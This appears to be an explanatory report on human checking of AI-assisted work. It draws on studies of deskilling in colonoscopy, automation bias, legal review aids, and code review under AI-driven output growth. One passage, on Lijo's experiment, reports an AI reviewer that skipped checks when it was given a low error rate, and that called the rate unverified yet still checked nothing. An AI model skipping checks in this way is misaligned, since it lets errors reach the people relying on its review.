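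The Polish patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The first row of the table gives some reason to suspect this, because the doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they previously had without it. Alternatively, the software may not have fully made up for the doctors' reduced attention. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

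Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, and a more ordinary period often follows an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same.

The Norwegian result, by contrast, could hide a loss. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and they would probably have improved in that time anyway. Three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The confidence interval for this group is also wide enough to include a moderate loss or a moderate gain.

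Pedersen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. The case for lasting deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore weak at present. A temporary effect would still matter to a hospital, because if the software fails, its doctors may have to work without it just when they are most used to having it.

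These studies measured a skill that doctors need to check a colleague's examination, but none asked doctors to do such a check. A decline in that skill would suggest that doctors had become worse at checking, but a stable result doesn't show that they will look carefully at someone else's work.

### How can a supervisor teach someone who uses AI?

Supervisors can respond by asking learners about their use of AI and using the conversation to teach. Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method for this called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on how to use AI. *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides from the US health system Ochsner, gives typical questions for each step. It presents the method as a version of the "One-Minute Preceptor", an existing format for short teaching conversations on the ward.

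Suppose a trainee discusses a case with a language model, then tells her supervisor that the patient has pneumonia. The patient is breathless, has a slight fever and had a knee operation three weeks ago.

- **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks what she thought before she consulted the model and what she typed into it. Teaching material from the AAAAI (2026), a US association of allergy specialists, recommends asking the learner to "think out loud" at this point. She says that she had considered pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. She told the model about the fever and the breathlessness, but not about the operation.
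- **Evidence.** He asks what supports pneumonia and what counts against it. The fever supports it, she says, but the chest X-ray is clear. He also asks whether she read the guideline that the model cited, and she admits that she didn't open it.
- **Feedback.** He asks where her reasoning differed from the model's answer, and which was right. She realises that she stopped considering a clot when the model put pneumonia first, although she had learned nothing new about the patient.
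- **Teaching.** He explains that recent surgery makes a clot more likely, and they arrange a test for it. He also points out that the model couldn't take the operation into account because she hadn't mentioned it.
- **Recommendation.** Next time, he suggests, she should write down her own list of possible diagnoses before she asks, include the patient's recent history, and ask the model what would count against its answer.

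He might have noticed from her note alone that pneumonia was a poor fit, but not that she had suspected a clot and abandoned the idea. The first step shows him this, so he can also teach her not to give up a good suspicion so easily.

This case is invented, and it goes unusually well. The evidence for the method is indirect. Medical Brief, a medical news service, describes the review's frameworks as conceptual and based on more than 70 earlier publications about education, psychology and human use of AI. Those publications give reasons to expect the method to help, but a review of this kind can't show that trainees taught this way reason better, or that their supervisors catch more errors. Researchers could test the method by assigning some supervisors to use it and others to teach as usual, then comparing how their trainees handle new cases in which the AI's answer is wrong.

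The first step also depends on the trainee being honest. According to Ochsner's slides, residents use AI "badly — and privately" when supervisors don't demonstrate their own use of it. If a supervisor treats any use of AI as cheating, trainees may describe reasoning they never did. In Google Summer of Code, one organisation let applicants who had broken its AI rules rewrite their proposals, and accepted some of those who did.

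Mentors in the programme had independently arrived at similar questions. When a mentee's code looked AI-assisted, one mentor interviewed by Xing and colleagues asked why the mentee had chosen that approach and how they had checked it, without accusing them of using AI. Written questions are easy to pass on to a language model, and one mentor received AI-generated answers. Others therefore used live interviews, in which applicants shared their screens and wrote code while the mentor watched. Such interviews take time that volunteers may not have. Even when the author had disclosed using AI, reviewing the code took one mentor an estimated 20 to 30% longer because he ran extra tests.

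Xing and colleagues argue that projects should make rules about what contributors understand, not about who or what wrote the code. A mentor enforcing a ban on AI-written code must work out where the code came from, which one interviewee called "next to impossible". If contributors must instead be able to explain their code, the mentor can ask them to do so and correct any misunderstandings in the same conversation.

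## Does a second person catch errors that an AI aid introduces?

If a hospital worries that junior doctors rely too much on software, it can ask a senior doctor to check their reports. This only helps if the senior catches errors that the juniors let through. Few experiments have tested how well one person checks a colleague's AI-assisted work. Most of the evidence comes from older automation, and from pairs who watched the same system or inspected the same images one after the other. The second person helped a great deal in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others.

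Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that automation can cause. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't report it. For example, a junior might overlook a bleed because the software didn't mark it. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a junior reports a bleed because the software marked a harmless shadow.

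### Two people watching the same automation

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied both errors with a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked alone. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that told them when to respond. These students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

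The monitor failed to report six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. The monitor was still useful overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

A second experiment tested whether a partner would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs, each with a pilot and a co-pilot. The pilot operated the controls, while the co-pilot watched the same displays and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring. This time the automated monitor failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Pairs did not differ significantly from people working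 alone. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), reports the same finding.

A partner could have made a large difference. People missed about 31% of the unreported events. If two people each miss 31% and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. Given how much the scores varied, an experiment of this size would probably have detected a benefit that large but could easily have missed a small one.

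The experiment doesn't show why the partner added so little. Both students saw the same monitor, so both may have waited for its prompts. Each may also have relied on the other to watch the gauges. The co-pilot was busy with arithmetic and had to tell the pilot about anything they noticed, because only the pilot could press the buttons. Researchers could isolate the effect of sharing the monitor by comparing pairs in which both members see its messages with pairs in which only one does. The experiment with solo students shows that a monitor makes one person less watchful, but not how often it leads two people to miss the same event.

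Real crews can also share a mistaken belief about their equipment. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, describes Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The pilots probably hadn't noticed that their autopilot was still holding a compass heading instead of following the programmed route. A second pilot offers little protection if both pilots assume the autopilot has switched to the route and nothing alerts them.

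Skitka's team also tried three ways of making people more careful. They told some students that they must verify every instruction from the monitor, and they displayed the word "Verify" next to the instructions for half of the participants. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Students who were taught about both types of error and how to prevent them averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they made no fewer omission errors. One likely reason is that people can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the monitor doesn't report. If a hospital required the senior to verify every mark the software makes, he might follow the rule perfectly and still never look for an unmarked bleed.

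The students were not trained pilots, and the simulator was much simpler than a cockpit. A parallel experiment at NASA used professional pilots and found that two-person crews also made these errors. But it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the second pilot helped.

### When each person leaves the checking to the other

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) provides clearer evidence that people rely on each other. In two experiments, participants cross-checked an automated process while doing other tasks. Some were solely responsible for the cross-checking, and others shared the responsibility with a partner. Among those with partners, one group expected an evaluation of only the team's performance, while the other expected feedback on their individual performance.

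Participants who expected only a team evaluation checked less often than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer failures. When Cymek combined the two partners' results, the pair did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

This comparison isolates social loafing well because both groups had a partner and the same automation, and differed only in whether they expected anyone to assess their individual work. People made the effort when they expected individual feedback, so the lost effort was not an unavoidable result of having a partner.

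Loafing may not explain the whole loss, however. Suppose someone working alone finds 60% of failures, and each partner in a pair finds 25% fewer, or 45%. The pair would still find 70% if their misses were unrelated, so they would also have to miss many of the same failures to do no better than one person. But if someone working alone finds 90%, loafing is enough to cancel the benefit, because each partner would find 68% and together they would find 89%.

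Telling people that they are accountable may not make them feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave some airline pilots in a simulator instructions meant to make them feel accountable, but the instructions had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers made this comparison only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

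An organisation could apply the 2018 result by recording what each person found. If a hospital records only that two doctors approved a report, neither learns whether their own check worked. It could instead tell the senior doctor how many of the juniors' errors he caught last month and how many he missed that were found later. The participants in Cymek's experiments only expected such feedback during a short session, so the result doesn't show how a real feedback programme would work over several years.

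People also adjust their effort to their partner's record. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a document-checking experiment in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. If an AI aid makes a junior's reports more accurate, a senior may therefore check them less carefully. That would save time on the many correct reports but make the senior more likely to miss the few errors that remain. No experiment described here tests this directly with AI-assisted reports.

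### Pairs that found more than one person

Cymek's 2024 study had a much more encouraging result. In two experiments, with 60 and 57 participants, people searched 320 blurred images that imitated mammograms. They moved the mouse to sharpen small areas, and had to mark every letter E and ignore the similar letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E.

Some participants worked alone, and others believed that they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that Cymek had prepared but presented as the first inspector's. These marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images, but all nine targets in the last quarter were unmarked. This imitated a reliable colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

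| Average targets found, out of nine | Marks hidden | Marks visible, last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 |
| At least one of the two inspectors | 6.38 | 6.06 |

When the marks were hidden, pairs found 71% of the targets, and people working alone found 40%. Two independent searches by people working alone would have found about 65%, so there was no sign of loafing. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors spent 8.9, and people working alone spent 7.6. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone was not significant. The second inspectors' shorter searches did little harm in this case, because pairs still found almost twice as many targets as one person.

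These pairs may have done better than the students in the flight simulator because they worked separately, had only one task, and had no automated monitor to prompt them, so they had to search every image themselves. In earlier experiments by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. The second checker made much less effort after seeing a reliable partner's results, but not when the results were hidden. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain why people loafed more in those experiments. If so, a senior who checks reports between his own patients may be more likely to loaf than one who only checks reports. Even in the chemical experiments, though, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

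The scoring in the image experiments also favoured the pairs. Cymek counted a target as found if either inspector marked it, so the two never had to agree, and their computers weren't actually connected. In a hospital, a senior who sees a possible bleed that the junior didn't report has to decide whether the junior was wrong, and may wrongly decide that the junior was right. The experiments therefore show how many targets two people can find between them, which may be more than a real team would act on.

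Pairs also produced more false alarms. With hidden marks, they averaged 3.0 across the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for one person. That is few for so many images, but in a clinic each one could mean another test for a healthy patient.

### Looking without noticing

Even a careful checker can also be misled by a machine's earlier inspection. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects.

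The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the 320 images. In the last quarter, the robot missed five of 24 defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and students working after the robot found 3.3. The students working after the robot therefore missed about 34%, compared with 15% for those working alone.

Both groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same area, and said they had tried hard. A supervisor who measured only how long they worked would have noticed no difference. Cymek and her colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept looking over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

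The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from five defects and a small group of students. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looked only for worse performance with the robot, but the reported test statistic would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The robot's inspection was also staged, using marks the researchers had prepared.

No human colleague had checked the boards in this experiment, so it isolates the effect of a machine's inspection on one person. It suggests that two people reviewing an AI-assisted scan could make the same error even if neither relies on the other. If the software misses a bleed, the junior and the senior both see the unmarked image, and each may look at the right area without recognising the blood. Measuring how often this happens would require an experiment with two human readers.

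### Does rank keep people quiet?

A second person may notice an error but hesitate to contradict someone more senior. None of these experiments isolates this effect. In the flight simulator, Skitka's team randomly assigned students to be pilot or co-pilot, so the pilot had no more experience than the co-pilot and no power over the co-pilot's career. The inspectors in the image experiments never met.

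Evidence about how rank affects checking comes mainly from workplaces. In many hospitals, for example, a second nurse checks the dose of a medicine before a patient receives it. Interview studies that Cymek reviews describe how this can fail when people feel less responsible because someone else is also checking, skip the check when they are short of time, or defer to authority. These accounts help explain how a double-check can become a formality, but they don't show how many medication errors double-checking prevents.

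Suppose a doctor uses software to calculate a dose, and a nurse thinks the result is too high. She may stay quiet because she assumes the doctor has considered something she hasn't and would have noticed if the software were wrong. But he may have accepted the number without checking it. If he gave her only the prescription and the patient's weight, she would at least form her own view before seeing his answer.

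Airlines have tried to make it easier for junior crew members to speak up. Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain that a series of accidents blamed on crews led to crew resource management, training that teaches pilots to use their teammates' opinions and abilities. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, a study of serious events in commercial aviation from 2000 to 2020, suggests that speaking up is still difficult. In most of these events, the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring. Researchers had described the same pattern in the 1990s.

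This would fit co-pilots being reluctant to challenge captains, but there are other explanations. Captains may fly more than half of all flights, or take the controls when conditions are difficult. To separate these from the effect of rank, researchers would need to know who was flying on comparable flights without serious events. They could also test the effect of rank in a simulator by planting the same error in the captain's work on some flights and the co-pilot's on others, then recording whether the other pilot noticed it and whether they said anything. Both measures matter because a co-pilot who never sees the error needs different help from one who sees it and stays silent.

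A co-pilot may still be needed even if, like the one in the student experiment, they do little to prevent automation errors. They can also take over if the captain falls ill, or fly the aircraft while the captain deals with a fault. Some proposals would let one pilot fly an airliner alone for part of a journey while the other rests. As with Hopkin's air traffic supervisors, an airline would first have to reassign every essential function that the second pilot performs.

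### What if the checker has an AI aid too?

An AI aid could also help the checker, especially with searching long documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this with debt cases from Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the creditor has met the legal requirements. Staff lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

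Many errors get through. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had another type of error, which the creditor should have corrected before the judgment.

The researchers built an assistant that uses a language model to check each requirement. It recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, explains why, and links to the relevant passages in the case files. A reviewer can open the document that should contain the date of the last payment and check whether it does. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people rely more on wrong answers, while evidence that people could verify helped reduce that reliance.

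In the study, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and were then randomly assigned to review cases with or without the assistant, with up to 10 minutes per case. Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and spent 12.8 seconds (about 26%) less on each.

Accuracy is not the same as catch rate, because reviewers can also improve by wrongly rejecting fewer valid cases. The published rates make it possible to work out how many defects each group caught:

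| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| All requirements | 89 | 67 | 75 |

The catch rate rose from 75% to 84%, and six of the eight additional defects caught concerned a single requirement. Students with the assistant made roughly 75 more correct decisions, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from wrongly rejecting fewer valid items. That reduction is useful to a court, because each wrong rejection causes delay and extra work. But the results are much weaker evidence that the assistant helps people find errors they would otherwise miss, especially since there were so few defects of each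 type.

Students who used the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that students without it had judged correctly. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and for most requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. This suggests they did more than approve its answers, although the difference in accuracy was not shown to be statistically significant.

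More time and a checklist may also have made a large difference. Even without AI, students caught 8 of 11 defects of the most serious type. In one sample of real cases, six had such defects, and the court had rejected none of them. The students had a list of requirements and up to 10 minutes per case, while court staff had about four minutes and no standard checklist. The samples and reviewers differed, so this is not a fair test of the court's staff. But a court could try a checklist before it buys an AI system, then test whether the system improves on the checklist alone.

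Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that experienced staff might use the assistant differently, and that people may rely on it more after weeks or months. They plan a year-long study with the court. The students in their experiment also checked documents from creditors, whereas a second-line checker would have to judge decisions that a colleague had made with AI.

Suppose a clerk uses an AI assistant to review a case, and a judge then uses the same assistant to check the clerk's recommendation. If the assistant misreads the date of the last payment, it may make the same mistake both times. The judge might then take the agreement between the clerk and the assistant as confirmation, even though both answers came from the same misreading. She could catch the error by opening the cited document, but she still wouldn't know whether the clerk had read it.

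## Do reviewers keep checking when AI raises output?

The checkers in these experiments had a fixed number of cases. At work, AI aids can also increase that number. If caseworkers draft letters twice as fast, their manager may receive twice as many, with no more time to read them. The manager can let letters wait, read each one faster or send some out unread. Software companies have unusually good records of how reviewers respond, because the tools developers use to share code also log who reviewed it and when.

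### How code review works

A developer who wants to change a shared program usually works on a separate copy, then submits the changes as a pull request. Colleagues can read the changed lines, ask questions, request corrections or approve the request. Someone then merges the request, which adds the changes to the main program. Later, the team packages many merged changes into a release for users.

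Code reviewers mostly inspect finished work, through the changed lines and the author's description of them. Many reviews were already superficial before AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which reviews tended to be brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals. So a quick approval today is weak evidence that AI has made a reviewer careless.

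### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used the tools.

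The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. More people were also writing code, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

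The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement.

People reviewed more, even though their share fell, because the total grew so much. The table combines the published shares with the growth in volume, and its figures are approximate because the shares are rounded.

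| | Before | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that went through without human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and most of the additional code was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

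A reviewer who approves work without commenting may still have read it carefully. The AI reviewer may already have raised the small points that a person would once have mentioned, so there is less left to comment on. As with the senior doctor's signature, the record shows that someone approved the work but not how closely they read it.

Reviewers also did not scrutinize AI-written code less than other code. The company labelled pull requests that it attributed to AI, and by the end these made up about 90% of the total. He and colleagues compared them with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, labelled pull requests were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The decline in human review therefore seems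 to have affected code in general.

Company policy also accounted for some of the decline in human review. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so reviewers who never received them weren't being careless. This also shortened the queue, because less code went through detailed review, which remained slow. The time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell. For those with a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

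### How much of this did AI cause?

He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences to estimate how much AI raised output. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after she starts using AI, a 30% increase. Over the same months, colleagues whose use of AI didn't change go from 20 to 22, a 10% increase. The researchers would attribute to AI only her growth beyond theirs, which is about 18% (1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.18). The method is called "staggered" because developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers lined up the data by each developer's starting month.

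The comparison assumes that, without AI, a developer's output would have changed in the same way as her colleagues'. Developers' output was flat before they adopted AI, which supports this assumption. The assumption would still fail if eager developers changed other habits in the month they started, for example by working longer hours. The researchers found that extra working days could explain at most a fifth of the total gain.

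The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level at April 2026 usage levels, well below the raw doubling, which includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. Two stricter versions of the method gave average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. AI probably increased output, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

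None of this applies to the figures on review, which He and colleagues present only as trends. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of heavier workloads from that of the new approval policy. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and had many new projects, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on their reviewers.

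### Why stable revert rates prove little

The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because the change caused a problem, so reverts might have become more common if weaker review had let many more faults through.

He and colleagues also found that in the week after merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers regard the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the results could miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

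The revert rate can stay the same while more faults go unnoticed, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it. Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests, of which 40 are faulty. People notice half of the faults and revert those 20 changes, so the revert rate is 2%. Later, the company merges 2,000, of which 120 are faulty. Fewer people have read the code, so they notice only a third of the faults and revert 40 changes. The revert rate is still 2%, but the share of faulty changes has risen from 4% to 6%, and the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 20 to 80.

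AI may also change which faults remain. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared how chatbots and AI agents, which can carry out a task in several steps, wrote code for statistical analysis. The agent removed almost all "loud" failures, in which the code didn't run or didn't return every result. It removed only about half of the "silent" ones, in which the code ran but gave a wrong value, so most of the remaining failures were silent. If commercial software follows the same pattern, the remaining errors are those least likely to prompt a revert.

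Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the whole change. At the usage seen in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old or new defects. AI tools also write more regular pull request titles, which may have made bug fixes easier to identify.

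### Who reviews code written by an AI agent?

Many AI agents now open pull requests themselves. Duma and colleagues analysed 33,596 of these requests on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and found that 61% had no recorded review.

People's pull requests often go unreviewed too. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests had no review, compared with 35% of the people's. According to the published counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's.

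Those reviewers handled agent-written code differently. People reviewed 17% of human-written requests without any AI reviewer, but only 6% of agent-written ones. About 26% of human comments on the agents' code were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's code. The rest ranged from detailed criticism to a simple "thanks", so they can't all count as careful review either.

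A person who tells the agent to fix a test may be the one who requested the code. Her instruction is then part of doing the work, and nobody else has checked it, even though the record shows a human reviewer. Conversely, a developer may read an agent's code line by line and merge it without leaving a review, so the check goes unrecorded. A company that wants to know whether a second person looked must record who requested the code as well as who commented on it.

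*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined the order in which people and AI reviewers commented on 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. When an AI agent began the review or several agents took part, decisions were faster than with human reviewers alone in two of the three groups of projects. In 75% to 95% of these reviews, an agent inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

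Part of the apparent gain in speed may come from how the researchers measured it. They divided the time to a decision by the number of changed lines, so a two-day decision on 1,000 lines counts as twice as fast as a two-day decision on 500. Reviews involving agents often covered larger changes.

The study also measures quality indirectly, by counting warning signs such as a missing description or a decision that takes more than two days. At least one sign appeared in 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI, compared with 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone. Most of the difference came from one sign: the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI tool that reviews everything will always trigger it. Relying on one tool may well narrow what reviewers notice, but the study doesn't show that reviews involving AI missed more bugs.

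*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that an earlier study by the same team found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds did not rise, but reviews were longer and had more comments. Both results suggest that AI-written code takes human reviewers more effort when they engage with it. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's software development research programme DORA, describes the same shift, in which an author quickly generates a huge change and the reviewer still has to go through every line.

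### Why more code doesn't mean as many more releases

If people insist on reviewing everything, the additional code may have to wait for review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

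After adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and opened about 150% more pull requests. But they contributed to only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this as a bottleneck, because people still have to review the code and prepare each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work needed at the next. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means that additional code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. If the human work stays fixed, the output of the next stage grows by this factor:

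[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which the amount of code grows, and σ is the elasticity. θ describes how strongly the next stage depends on code at the start. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. If σ is also 0.25, ρ is −3, and doubling the code raises output by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. The value of θ is invented, but the example shows why further speedups in coding can bring less and less benefit if review doesn't change.

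The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Demirer and colleagues didn't measure how long reviewers spent on each change. Releases might instead lag because teams lack good ideas for new features, or because each release now contains more. The study also relies mainly on public projects and is observational, although the researchers found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption.

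Their model assumes that AI-generated code is useless until a person reviews it. But at the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests eventually had no human review. A shortage of reviewers can therefore slow releases or reduce checking, depending on what the organisation allows. Managers who see output keeping pace with coding should find out whether review has kept pace too.

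### When is a check worth the time?

Checking everything may be a poor use of a reviewer's time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple rule for deciding when to check. If a full check takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through takes 10 hours (600 minutes) to fix, checking saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. Skipping the check leads to an average of 12 minutes of repairs per draft at an error rate of 2%, which is less than the check takes, but 60 minutes at 10%.

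This version of the rule assumes that the checker finds every error. If the checker finds only 75% of them, the check prevents three-quarters of the loss, and the threshold rises to 27/(0.75 × 600), or 6%. An AI reviewer that removes some errors first can also make a human check less worthwhile, but only if it removes the serious ones.

The result also depends on whose time counts. The reviewer spends the 27 minutes himself, but another team may lose the 10 hours. If only one of those hours falls on him, the check saves him time only when more than 45% of drafts contain an error. He could reasonably skip it to save his own time, even if his employer loses a lot of time as a result. Managers can reduce this conflict by setting aside time for reviews and counting it as part of his work.

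Lijo also asks how long to check when more time keeps finding more errors, but at a declining rate. Let q be the share of drafts with an error and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find one. After V minutes, the share with an undiscovered error is q × e^(−V/κ). Another minute is worthwhile until the expected saving falls to one minute. If an escaped error costs c minutes and repairing it in time costs R, a sensible checker stops when the remaining share is:

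κ / (c − R)

The result does not depend on the original error rate q. With κ at 5, c at 600 and R at 10, the checker stops when about 0.85% of drafts still have an undiscovered error. If 10% of drafts start with an error, he checks for about 12 minutes. If a better AI aid reduces this to 1%, he checks for less than one minute, but 0.85% of drafts still have an error when he stops. Improving the aid saves him time without making the final work more accurate, until the aid is so good that he no longer checks at all. Making errors quicker to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, reduces κ and therefore the share of drafts left with an error.

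This calculation describes an ideal checker who knows the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer has the wrong rate, but all of his reviewers were copies of one AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The model checked figures in short financial reports against company accounts. Its instructions used the same figures of 27 minutes for each check and 10 hours for a missed error.

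In one test, a model reviewed draft reports, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, it caught every error. When they gave the rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the reports went out with a wrong figure. This saved an average of 21 minutes per report but led to an expected loss of 135 minutes. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified but then checked nothing.

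An organisation that uses the rule therefore needs a good estimate of its own error rate. By Lijo's calculation, about 67 independently audited drafts without a single error are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 4.5%. But the auditors must catch the errors that exist, or the rate will seem lower than it is. The drafts must also resemble the work the rule will cover, since a low error rate in routine changes is weak evidence of a low rate in changes to a payment system. A company that stops human review before doing these audits can't know whether the decision was justified.

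### Can a mandatory sign-off protect the check?

An employer can require a senior person to approve AI-assisted work instead of leaving the decision to reviewers. According to press reports in March 2026, Amazon introduced this requirement for AI-assisted code changes after a series of outages. Amazon disputed that AI-written code caused them.

If AI-written code caused the outages, requiring senior approval would address a known source of trouble, though reviewers would still have to catch the faults. The rule might delay safe changes without fixing the original problem if the outages had other causes. A company could still reasonably want more experienced people to review AI-assisted code before it caused an outage. The public dispute doesn't show how many faults the approvals caught.

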